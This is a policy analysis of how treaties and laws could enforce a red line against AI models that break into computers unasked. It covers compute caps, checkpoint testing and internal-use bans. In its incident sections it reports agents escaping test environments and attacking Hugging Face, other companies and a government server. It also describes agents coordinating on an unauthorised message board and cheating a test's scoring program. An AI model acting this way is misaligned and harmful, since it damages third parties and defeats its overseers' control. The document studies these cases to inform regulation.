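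The government wanted to close a gap in the law. AI-generated abuse images were already illegal, but the specialised models that produced them were not, according to its factsheet on the Act. Offenders take an ordinary image model, train it further on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and sometimes sell the resulting model. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that traces such material, found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

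To prove the offence, a prosecutor must show that somebody made or adapted a model to produce abuse images, not just that the model can produce them. A general image model therefore remains legal even if some people misuse it, and the government promises in the factsheet that the offence will not criminalise AI developers. Purpose should usually be fairly easy to prove, because people who train a model on a large collection of abuse images do so deliberately.

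Drafters of a treaty on other behaviours could learn from the wording. The word "adapt" covers people who retrain a model that was lawful when they got it. Possession is a separate offence, so someone who finished making a model long ago still cannot lawfully keep it. METR's argument is about the danger of holding the parameters, so it supports a ban on possession more directly than a ban on training. The Act provides defences for people preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ministers can also permit other organisations to hold the models for testing. A treaty that banned possession of intrusive models would need similar exceptions, and governments would probably want a broad one for their own agencies.

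The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but much of it takes effect only on dates that ministers appoint. The official text of 25 August still labelled section 72, which bans making abuse-image models, "prospective", meaning that it was not yet in force and no court could convict anyone under it. Other parts of the Act started sooner. The first provisions began on 29 June, according to a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), and a group of offences on extreme pornography followed on 6 November, according to The Indian Express's *UK to ban porn depicting strangulation, incest from November 6* (2026). DWF also lists "image generators" among the measures that have started, but under the heading of intimate image abuse, so it may mean a separate offence.

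A red line on unasked intrusion mainly concerns cases where a company trains a model to finish programming tasks and then discovers that it has learned to bypass access controls. A purpose test for computer intrusion would miss these cases because the company didn't train the model to intrude, though it would cover someone who trains a model to rob banks.

Scher and colleagues have the same complaint about the international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. They point out that this wording does not prohibit making such a weapon by accident. Their own draft treaty reverses the burden of proof by having the parties assume that anyone who trains a model beyond its limits without authorisation was aiming for superintelligence. The parties therefore do not have to prove intent, but only because they test something else instead,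 usually the size of the training run.

### Limiting the size of the run

A developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts. For an ordinary language model, the total FLOP is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text the model trains on. A model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion FLOP, or 10²⁴. Everyone can agree on this arithmetic because it doesn't require judging how the model will behave.

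Scholefield and colleagues found that most proposals for international agreements use a threshold of this kind, but the level varies widely. Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹ FLOP, the governance researcher Robert Trager and his colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The highest of these figures is ten thousand times the lowest. The consequences of reaching the threshold also differ, and some proposals would only start closer oversight at that point. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so negotiators would treat each number as what it is, a judgement about how much caution is worth.

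Any threshold on training compute will miss some small but dangerous models. It also does not cover improvements made without training. Since OpenAI's o-series, developers have improved results by letting a model work on a problem for longer, and the extra FLOP do not count towards the size of the training run.

### Testing the model as it forms

Inspectors could instead test checkpoints during the run and stop it when they find the forbidden behaviour. Harmless models could continue at any size.

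By the time a test reveals the behaviour, a checkpoint that has it already exists. If inspectors test every ten days during a training run, the developer could hold a forbidden model for ten days, plus the time the tests take, before anyone knew. A treaty would have to settle whether the developer must delete that checkpoint, and whether it may go back to an earlier one and train differently from there.

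Early checkpoints are also hard to test. Before post-training, a model does not carry out tasks reliably, so testers have little chance to see whether it would break into a computer to complete one. To find out, they would have to give the checkpoint some post-training of their own, and the result would partly reflect what they had taught it.

Tests of finished models have limits too. Scholefield and colleagues report that no one yet knows how to make evaluations valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that small changes to a prompt's wording can greatly alter the results. Britain's AI Security Institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

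The inspectors may also be testing too early. Janků describes a case in which researchers got a model to follow harmful instructions by training it on only a few bad examples. Removing safeguards this way can cost as little as $200. He also cites findings by Google DeepMind and OpenAI on scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools or guides it through a task in steps. Scaffolding can give a model dangerous capabilities that it did not show on its own, including offensive cyber capabilities. A checkpoint that passed every test could therefore become dangerous when a customer connects it to hacking tools. A training ban would not cover that step, because it involves no training.

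Inspectors can reduce this problem by testing each checkpoint with the best tools available, and after some deliberately harmful training. They would then learn what a competent user or thief could do with the model now, but they could not test it with tools that nobody has written yet.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues combine a size limit with tests of checkpoints, and set out the rules in more detail than most other proposals do. The United States and China would lead the agreement, make up its first executive council, and each have a veto. A technical body would run it from day to day. Scher and colleagues treat their thresholds as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

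| Size of the run, in FLOP | Training a new model | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

Post-training includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Without the stricter limit on post-training, a developer could take a model already well above the cap and train it with almost another 10²⁴ FLOP.

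Before a run that needs approval, the developer would report all the run's code and data and an estimate of the FLOP it would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors could refuse or demand changes. They would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list. During the run, the technical body could ask for checkpoints, including the finished model. If it found "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it could pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it judged them safe to resume.

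Governments that had agreed on behavioural red lines could use this power to pause training when a model crosses one. Scher and colleagues do not list the behaviours that would justify a pause, but a model that kept breaking out of its practice environment would be an obvious candidate. Most prohibited runs would be banned because of their size, and the red lines would be used to pause runs that the size limit allows.

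Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the developer has to wait for both signatures, so a government could hold up a rival's project by delaying its signature. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has another version of the treaty. Under Article IV of that version, the developer may go ahead if the authority does not respond within 30 days, although the authority can extend the period.

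Small training runs would still go unmonitored. If an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, costs $2 to $3 an hour to rent and runs at half its peak speed, then $200 buys between 1 × 10²⁰ and 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is less than a fiftieth of the amount at which monitoring would begin, so anyone could remove an existing model's refusals in the way Janků describes without telling the technical body. The definition of a training run is also unclear about whether twenty small runs on the same model count as one.

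A fixed cap would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what now takes 243 times as much. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to cut the cap to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, well below the draft's current monitoring threshold. Eventually they would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the FLOP needed by as much as about two years of progress.

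This is why the draft restricts research as well as training. MIRI's *Summary* lists the restricted subjects, including methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading a training run across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would supervise some of this work, and the parties would prohibit the rest. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis could continue. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea and defend it here only as a necessity. They are right that a size limit would not last long without it. But sharing certain ideas would then breach the treaty, and governments would find ideas much harder to track than chips, which the rest of the draft depends on monitoring.

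The cap is also below the training compute of many models already in use. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, four and five times the limit. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. People could keep using these models, but developers would need an exemption to train new ones on that scale. The technical body could grant exemptions for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

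Limits on training could make bad behaviour harder to correct, which is awkward for a treaty about behaviour. Suppose a model trained before the agreement sometimes breaks into computers without being asked. Its developer could not train a better-behaved replacement of the same size, and could use no more than 10²³ FLOP on a post-training run to correct the fault. The faulty model could stay in service unless another rule required its removal.

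Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low cap, partly because they expect training methods to improve before any agreement takes effect. They also acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They accept a shorter breakout time by letting countries keep their chips instead of requiring them to destroy them. The halt might last for decades, and they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

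If the cap's supporters are right about superintelligence, these restrictions are a modest burden, but they are disproportionate if the aim is only to enforce a red line on computer intrusion. The cap would stop every large new model to prevent a fault that many of them would not have and that developers can sometimes correct. Smaller hacking models would be left to the inspectors' judgement or not reviewed at all.

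### Permission on conditions

Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder treaty, under which a large training run would lead to scrutiny but would not automatically be illegal. National AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold for scrutiny. They or other public bodies would test each model above it during development, at intervals the institutes approve, with access to some or all of the model's inner workings. Auditors would also examine the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to ensure that development paused.

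The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and it has no exemption for an international laboratory, unlike some other proposals. Tolga Bilge, for example, would let a joint laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP but ban everyone from exceeding 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues would apply the same rules to everyone, with the advantage that no laboratory could build models forbidden to the others.

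The institutes could also require a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the developer has kept the risks below a set level. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. Such a rule could have applied to GPT-6.1 Astra during training, months before the question of release came up.

Safety cases come from industries that can measure their risks better than AI developers can. Scholefield and colleagues cite America's nuclear regulator, which aims for a reactor's core to be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate how often such damage will occur from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable data on how often a model will break into a computer in situations that its testers did not think of.

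Britain's AI Security Institute has published an outline of a safety case on offensive cyber capabilities, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI. It is for developers who want to show that their model is unable to do serious harm. This is the easiest kind of safety case to make, but a developer whose model is plainly good at hacking can no longer make it. That developer has to argue that the model will not misuse the skill or that its safeguards will hold. Either argument requires evidence about the model's propensities, which is the hardest kind to get.

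Much therefore depends on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, assumes that governments will have to prove the danger. He wants tests convincing enough to persuade policymakers to stop a training run, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps people without expertise to make a biological weapon. Such a test would be easier to arrange for computer intrusion, because testers can watch a model attack a practice network. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to give positive evidence of safety. They concede that nobody can yet provide the ideal kind, an explanation of how a model reaches its conclusions.

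Scholefield and colleagues do not quite choose between these positions. They write that the institutes should be convinced a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the duty to pause applies only once the institutes have determined that the risk is unacceptable. The proposal leaves unclear whether training may continue while the institutes are unsure, as they often would be halfway through a run.

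## The case for extending the ban to internal use

A government could allow developers to train any model but forbid them to deploy one that shows the forbidden behaviour, whether inside or outside the company. The developer could still keep the model, test it under containment and try to correct the fault. This would avoid the main difficulty with a training ban, which is that someone has to predict before a training run how the finished model will behave. It would also prevent the developer's own staff from using a model that was unfit for customers. The model could still be stolen, because its parameters would stay on the developer's servers.

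### Why the best models may stay inside

In April 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made the case for regulating internal use in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can use them, and may never release some of them.

AI companies' reasons for keeping their best models internal are mainly commercial. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has, so a model that can do their job may be worth more to the company than to any customer. A company with hundreds of researchers might gain the equivalent of tens of millions more, and the income from selling access to the model could be small by comparison. Selling access would also let competitors use the model. If a company believes that whoever first matches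 human ability will take the whole market, it has a reason to stop releasing or even discussing its best work.

Stix and colleagues had little public evidence. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023. The company Safe Superintelligence says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which suggests that it will not release any earlier system. But OpenAI gave its staff GPT-6 Astra only weeks before launching it in 2026, so competition for customers can still lead a company to release a leading model quickly. There is good evidence that companies use their best models internally before releasing them, but the claim that they will stop selling them is a forecast.

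Internal models may also have weaker safeguards. Companies train the models they sell to refuse harmful requests, partly because the users are strangers and a public failure would hurt the company's reputation. Employees are easier to trust, and safeguards often make a model less useful. Researchers also work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Yet an internal model may have much wider access than a customer's chatbot. It might read and change the company's private code, start training runs, or alter the software that monitors it. Stix and colleagues admit that much of this is speculation, since outsiders cannot see what companies do. Weaker safeguards are also not inevitable, since OpenAI reportedly used its GPT-6.2 models in-house under controls similar to those for customers.

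A red line on computer intrusion is hard to apply to a model with wide access, because a model that has permission to enter every system in the company cannot enter any of them without authorisation. A developer could therefore reduce the number of breaches of the red line by granting the model more access, which would make it more dangerous. A treaty would have to require tests in which some systems are off limits, whatever permissions the company gives the model in daily work.

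Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test a model for scheming, in which it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, before using it internally. They also recommend that companies limit who may use the model and share its test results with selected government agencies. They do not propose a ban, but they found stricter rules in other industries. In the United States, nobody may possess or use Ebola virus without a certificate from the health department, even if they never intend to sell anything. Pesticide makers need a permit to test a new product before marketing it.

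### Four frameworks and their gaps

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, January 2026) examines how four sets of rules deal with internal use: the EU's AI Act together with its code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced. It identifies three gaps: it is often unclear whether the rules apply to internal use, developers assess systems at fixed points although the systems keep changing, and regulators lack the information they need to intervene.

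| Framework | Does it apply to internal use? | When must the developer reassess? | What does the regulator learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, with an exemption for scientific research | When the model changes materially, in the developer's judgement | A general safety framework and serious incidents; detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
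| California's SB 53 | Yes, but one key term has no definition | Every year for the safety framework; summaries of internal risks every three months | Summaries without the test data; incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | Summaries without the test data; incidents within 72 hours; a register of developers |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers must supply material, but the ban on deployment applies only outside the company | No rule for gradual change; yearly plan updates to Congress | Code, training data and parameters, if it asks |

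Companies usually release products in numbered versions because customers want stability, but internal systems don't have this constraint. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses an internal system in January and then changes it every day in February, with more training, new tools and new tasks. By March the system may be able to do far more, even though no single change was large enough to require a report. The company may also have made several variants, each developing differently. A model that was within a red line in January's tests might be well over it by March.

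The EU's code of practice deals with this better than the two American state laws, which let the developer set its own criteria. The code names events that can require an updated report, such as giving a model more tools or computing power. But the developer has to reassess only if it has reason to believe that the change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case. A treaty could instead require the developer to add up all the changes since the last test, so that many small ones would eventually trigger another test.

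A regulator that lacks information may also be unable to use its legal powers. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy could demand the parameters of any model the bill covered, but it might not know about a model that never left the company. New York's register would identify the large developers, but not the models they use internally.

Kwon and Casper suggest, among other penalties, that regulators could stop a company from releasing models until it shows that its internal use complies. This would pressure a company that depends on sales, but not the kind of company Stix and colleagues describe, which keeps its best model to itself.

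### Telling work from research

Legislators can easily write a law that covers internal use. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed AI laws and found several that do, at least on a natural reading. Some American bills count anyone who operates an AI system "for internal use" as a deployer, and Colorado's AI Act defines deploying a high-risk system simply as using it. But a ban written in those terms would also stop the developer from testing a faulty model. It is harder to write a ban that permits research and testing without letting the company use the model for ordinary work and call that research or testing.

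Suppose engineers know their model breaks into other people's computers to save time, but still have it write code for training its successor. The company could call this research into what the model can do, a demanding test, or part of developing the next model. All three might be true, but the company also keeps the code and relies on it.

The EU's AI Act applies to systems that a developer puts into service for its "own use in the Union", and Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that this covers internal use. If so, the Act's exemption for testing and development would end once the company started using the system. Article 2(6) separately exempts systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The model in the example would probably not qualify, since a general coding model has many purposes and the company is using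 it to improve a product.

Pistillo separates scientific from product-oriented research by the scale and purpose of the work, an approach he borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation. Deliberately training a small model to misbehave in order to study the fault would count as scientific. A project to get more work out of the company's chips would be product-oriented. He acknowledges that the distinction is not always clear. Some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and a training method that begins as an experiment may end up in the next commercial model.

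General-purpose models pose a further difficulty, because the Act applies to them when a developer places them on the market, not when it puts them into service. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, offers a way round this by treating a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. An internal coding agent would normally meet this condition.

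However, the same recital excludes a model that its developer uses only for internal work, if that work is "not essential" to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. The developer could argue that its engineers would have built the successor without the model. A regulator could reply that the successor is a product and that the model wrote much of the code used to build it. That reply gets stronger as companies automate more of the work. Pistillo mentions this exclusion only in a footnote, although it may be the best argument against his reading. He does describe the whole question as open.

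Whether the Act applies also depends on location. An American company could let only its American staff use the model, though Pistillo thinks the Act might still apply if employees in Europe used the code it wrote. Even then, the developer would mainly have to assess and reduce risks, because the prohibitions in Article 5 do not mention computer intrusion. Companies that sign the code of practice also promise to keep developing or using a model only if they find its most serious risks acceptable, but they set the criteria themselves.

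California's and New York's laws use almost the same wording. In both, "deploy" means giving a third party access, so the model in the example has not been deployed. But large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they review risks before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to hours of use, the number of employees or the share of the company's code. Having a model write most of its successor's code would surely count as extensive use, but having ten engineers use one for the most sensitive part might not, although that could do more damage.

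Another clause requires the framework to cover catastrophic risks from any internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight. Neither clause forbids the company from using the model. However, the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to comply with its own framework. If a company promised in its framework not to use intrusive models internally, California could penalise it for breaking that promise. The company could later drop the promise if it published the new framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

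California had earlier come close to a real ban on internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million, and to some large modifications of them. If such a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill would have barred its developer from releasing it, or from using it for any purpose not "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model or to compliance with the law.

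Writing code for a successor would fall outside that exception, because it is not part of training or evaluating the model that writes the code. The word "exclusively" would also make it hard for a company to describe useful work as a test. The legislators seem to have had this kind of case in mind, since developers would have had to explain how their tests dealt with the danger that a model could help create another.

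A company might still have evaded the wording by presenting the successor as a further-trained version of the same model. It could also have drawn its reinforcement learning tasks from its real backlog of programming work, so that training produced code it could use. A treaty could prevent this by forbidding the developer to keep the output of exempt training and tests for any other purpose.

For a red line on intrusion, the larger problem with SB 1047 is its definition of critical harm. The definition required mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, except for harms involving weapons of mass destruction and a residual category of comparable harms. A company could have kept using a model that sometimes broke into other people's computers, as long as harm on that scale was unlikely. A treaty could keep the bill's wording on use but replace "critical harm" with the forbidden behaviour.

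The governor vetoed SB 1047, and the legislature passed SB 53 a year later. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the later law. SB 53 requires developers to report on the risks of internal use, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden that use.

### The ARI blueprint

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a federal law that would treat internal and external use alike. It uses "deployment" to mean both. The law would apply to developers that had trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would have to publish safety frameworks that met federal standards on five kinds of risk, including offensive cyber capability and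 loss of control. Government examiners would test the models and inspect the companies' safety practices.

ARI wants the standards to stop companies from deploying systems that "exhibit previously prohibited behavior", so they could include a behavioural red line. If a company and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, ARI would require the company to halt further development or deployment until they agreed. Scholefield and colleagues, by contrast, left it unclear whether a developer may continue while regulators are unsure.

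ARI would also create an emergency power for dangers not anticipated in the standards. Senior officials could order a company to stop developing a model, using it internally or releasing it. The order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. To win the extension, the government would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was already happening or about to happen, and the company could appeal.

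This power would suit an attack in progress, such as the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face. It would be harder to use against a model that had broken into a few practice machines during tests, because the government would have little evidence of imminent severe harm. In that case the government would have to rely on the ordinary standards, so those standards would need to include the red line from the start.

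ARI says its plan would replace ad hoc intervention by the Trump administration, which it claims regularly blocks the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. ARI does not name any model that the administration has blocked.

Developers would also report every three months on how far they had automated their own AI research. They would disclose, for example, the share of computing power they gave to autonomous work and the share of results a person checked. They would have to report any major change within four business days. A regulator could then see roughly how much the current model was helping to build its successor, which would be a better basis for a rule than the word "extensively".

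### What companies and researchers could lose

Companies object that an internal-use rule would expose trade secrets. The government would have to know what a model can do, what it is working on and how the company tested it, all of which would interest a competitor. Kwon and Casper accept that the concern is legitimate but note that banks, nuclear operators and drug companies already give regulators confidential information. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, and exempts their reports on internal risks from California's public-records law. ARI proposes similar protection. These measures prevent lawful disclosure but not theft. A government office with details of every leading model would be an obvious target for spies, which is a good reason for inspectors to examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises.

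A badly drafted rule could also slow safety research. An exemption for contained experiments would let researchers keep studying faulty models, but it would not let a safety team use the new model to write software or propose experiments. This could become a serious obstacle. Stix and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's expectation that AI will eventually do the vast majority of the intellectual work on AI safety.

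However, the ban would apply only to models that had shown the forbidden behaviour, and the team could keep using an older model that had not. A model that ignores access controls to finish a job is also a poor choice for work on those controls. The team would lose most if every available model had shown the behaviour, since the ban would then take away the team's best tools for correcting it.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies would decide for themselves whether they are using a system for research or for ordinary work. Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators should consider what the system does, regardless of what the company calls the activity. Regulators could ask whether the company relies on the system's output, whether the system has access to sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These questions are sensible, but regulators would depend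 on the company for most of the answers.

A regulator could check a numerical limit more easily. American rules on new chemicals include something like a numerical limit, since they relax the requirements for research only if the manufacturer makes no more of the substance than the research reasonably needs. For AI, Kwon and Casper mention a cap on the total computing power a company may use to run a model before it complies with the rules.

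Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters to process each token. Running it takes roughly two FLOP per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A test with 54,000 tasks of 100,000 tokens each would need about 10²¹ FLOP, so a cap of 10²² FLOP would leave room for several such tests. A thousand engineers who each used ten million tokens a day would reach the cap in five days. But ten engineers working at the same rate could continue for 500 days, which is long enough for the model to help build a successor.

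A cap would therefore stop a company from relying on the model widely, but not from giving it to a small team with an important job. To cover that case, the exemption could also require the company to keep the model away from its working code and computers. Researchers could still let the model work on a copy of the company's code, as long as they did not put the model's changes into use.

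## Whether dangerous models cause harm before release

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' computers during training or testing. A deployment ban keeps dangerous models from outside users, but it doesn't prevent harm done before release. How far these incidents weaken the case for such a ban depends on the stage each model had reached, the damage it did, and whether better security would have prevented it.

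### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit security flaws. The agents were looking for solutions to the test, and nobody had told them to break into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, they ran code on 41 servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets with apparent links to hacking tests, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

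The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI employees used. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, but OpenAI was testing it with weaker safeguards than the customer version had. OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, called the prototype a "pre-release model" (OpenAI, 2026), which suggested that it would become a product. A week later, the company added that it had never intended to release the prototype.

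The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. It told the public on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

That was quick, but the first incidents had happened two months earlier, while OpenAI was still training new research models. On 13 May an agent in a training run used someone else's exposed Hugging Face login to search for a file. On 26 May other agents used such logins to create a repository on the site. A team at OpenAI noticed some forbidden internet access late that month, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI described the May events in its report of 26 August, 105 days after the first one.

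Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days through a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised. In a summary, Greenblatt says that about 1,200 agents took part, and that they found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. OpenAI limited the investigation to 7–13 July, so the investigators could check its account of the attack but not of May and June.

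### Break-ins during outside firms' tests

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into three real organisations in six runs. Irregular, a security firm, built the tests. Each model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access.

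Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name to its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, and 15 systems ran it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model then used stolen credentials to enter that company's infrastructure. The third model, an internal research prototype, broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

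Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August it found that an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic says all four cases happened in tests it regularly runs before release. For Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which both became products, this means the model was probably not yet on sale at the time of the break-in.

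Anthropic found the first three cases on 24 July and published them on 30 July. The earliest dated from April, so almost all of the delay in publishing it came before anyone at the company knew about it. Anthropic could not have relied on the victims to report the cases, because neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular. It guessed one password and found the other login details in public records, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Irregular told the affected AI companies about the problem in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm,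 Google confirms*. Google said it had not needed to announce them because Gemini had stopped before doing further damage and its safety checks had worked. Neither report establishes whether that version of Gemini was on sale.

Meta's case, also at Irregular, is harder to assess because accounts of it conflict. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts it among the cases where agents escaped a test environment and reached a real organisation. According to ETV Bharat, Meta said its model had not escaped a secure environment or carried out an advanced attack. Both accounts could be roughly true if the test environment was never properly isolated.

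### OpenAI's other cases

An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian Medicare portal. YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reported on 30 September that the agent had accessed non-public files and written files to an internal government server, and that Australia was conducting a forensic investigation. YAC News links the case to OpenAI's testing but does not date it, so readers cannot calculate the delay from its account.

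On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over its testing. The state says OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27 cases. IBTimes UK points out that losing control of an agent does not always mean a successful attack, and that no court has tested the allegations.

One case in the complaint happened on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. During a training run, an internal research model got out of its test environment and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours. The company had reported the episode by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India.

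| Case | Stage of the model | When it happened | When the developer learned | When the public learned | Delay from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: use of others' Hugging Face logins | In training | 13 May | Some signs in late May | 26 August | 105 days |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | Prototype never meant for release; GPT-5.6 Sol, on sale but under test | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 10 days |
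| OpenAI: outside chatbot | In training | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September | 5 days at most |
| OpenAI: Australian government server | Under test; unclear whether on sale | Unclear | Unclear | By 30 September | Unknown |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.6 | Early checkpoint under test | January | August | 9 September | 221–251 days |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a prototype | Under test, probably all unreleased | April onwards | 24 July | 30 July | 91–120 days for the earliest |
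| Google: Gemini | Under test; unclear whether on sale | May | Late July at the latest | 18 September | 110–140 days |
| Meta | Under test; unclear whether on sale | Unclear | Late July at the latest | By 19 September | Unknown |

Some delays are given as ranges because the companies dated those cases only by month. Infosecurity Magazine supplies the date of Anthropic's September disclosure. The public heard within days when a developer noticed a serious problem at once, and after at least three months otherwise. Google confirmed its case at least 49 days after Irregular's warning, which shows that a developer can know about a problem for weeks without disclosing it.

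### Which ban would have applied

A deployment ban would not have prevented the attack by OpenAI's prototype, which no outsider could use. Whether a ban would have blocked the release of GPT-5.6 Sol depends on what the regulator examined. A regulator who judged the model without its safeguards might have blocked it, whereas one who judged the whole product probably would have approved it. Either way, OpenAI could lawfully have continued testing the model that July.

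If Irregular itself ran a developer's unreleased model, the developer had given an outsider access, which a literal reading of a deployment ban would forbid. But drafters would almost certainly exempt independent testers, because a regulator needs them.

An internal-use ban would have covered less than it might seem, because the developers would have claimed the exception for contained testing in nearly all the cases above. A treaty could limit that exception to tests in which the containment holds. A developer would then be in breach whenever a model escaped from a test. This would give developers a strong incentive to secure their tests, but it would not protect the first victim of an escape.

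| Case | Deployment ban | Internal-use ban | Training ban on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two training-run cases | No | No, unless training counts as use | Yes |
| Attack on Hugging Face | No for the prototype; for GPT-5.6 Sol it could have stopped sales but not the test | Only if failed containment ends the testing exception | Yes |
| Anthropic, Google and Meta cases at Irregular | No, if outside testers are exempt | Only if failed containment ends the testing exception | Yes |
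| Australian government server | No, if the model was under test | Only if failed containment ends the testing exception | Yes |

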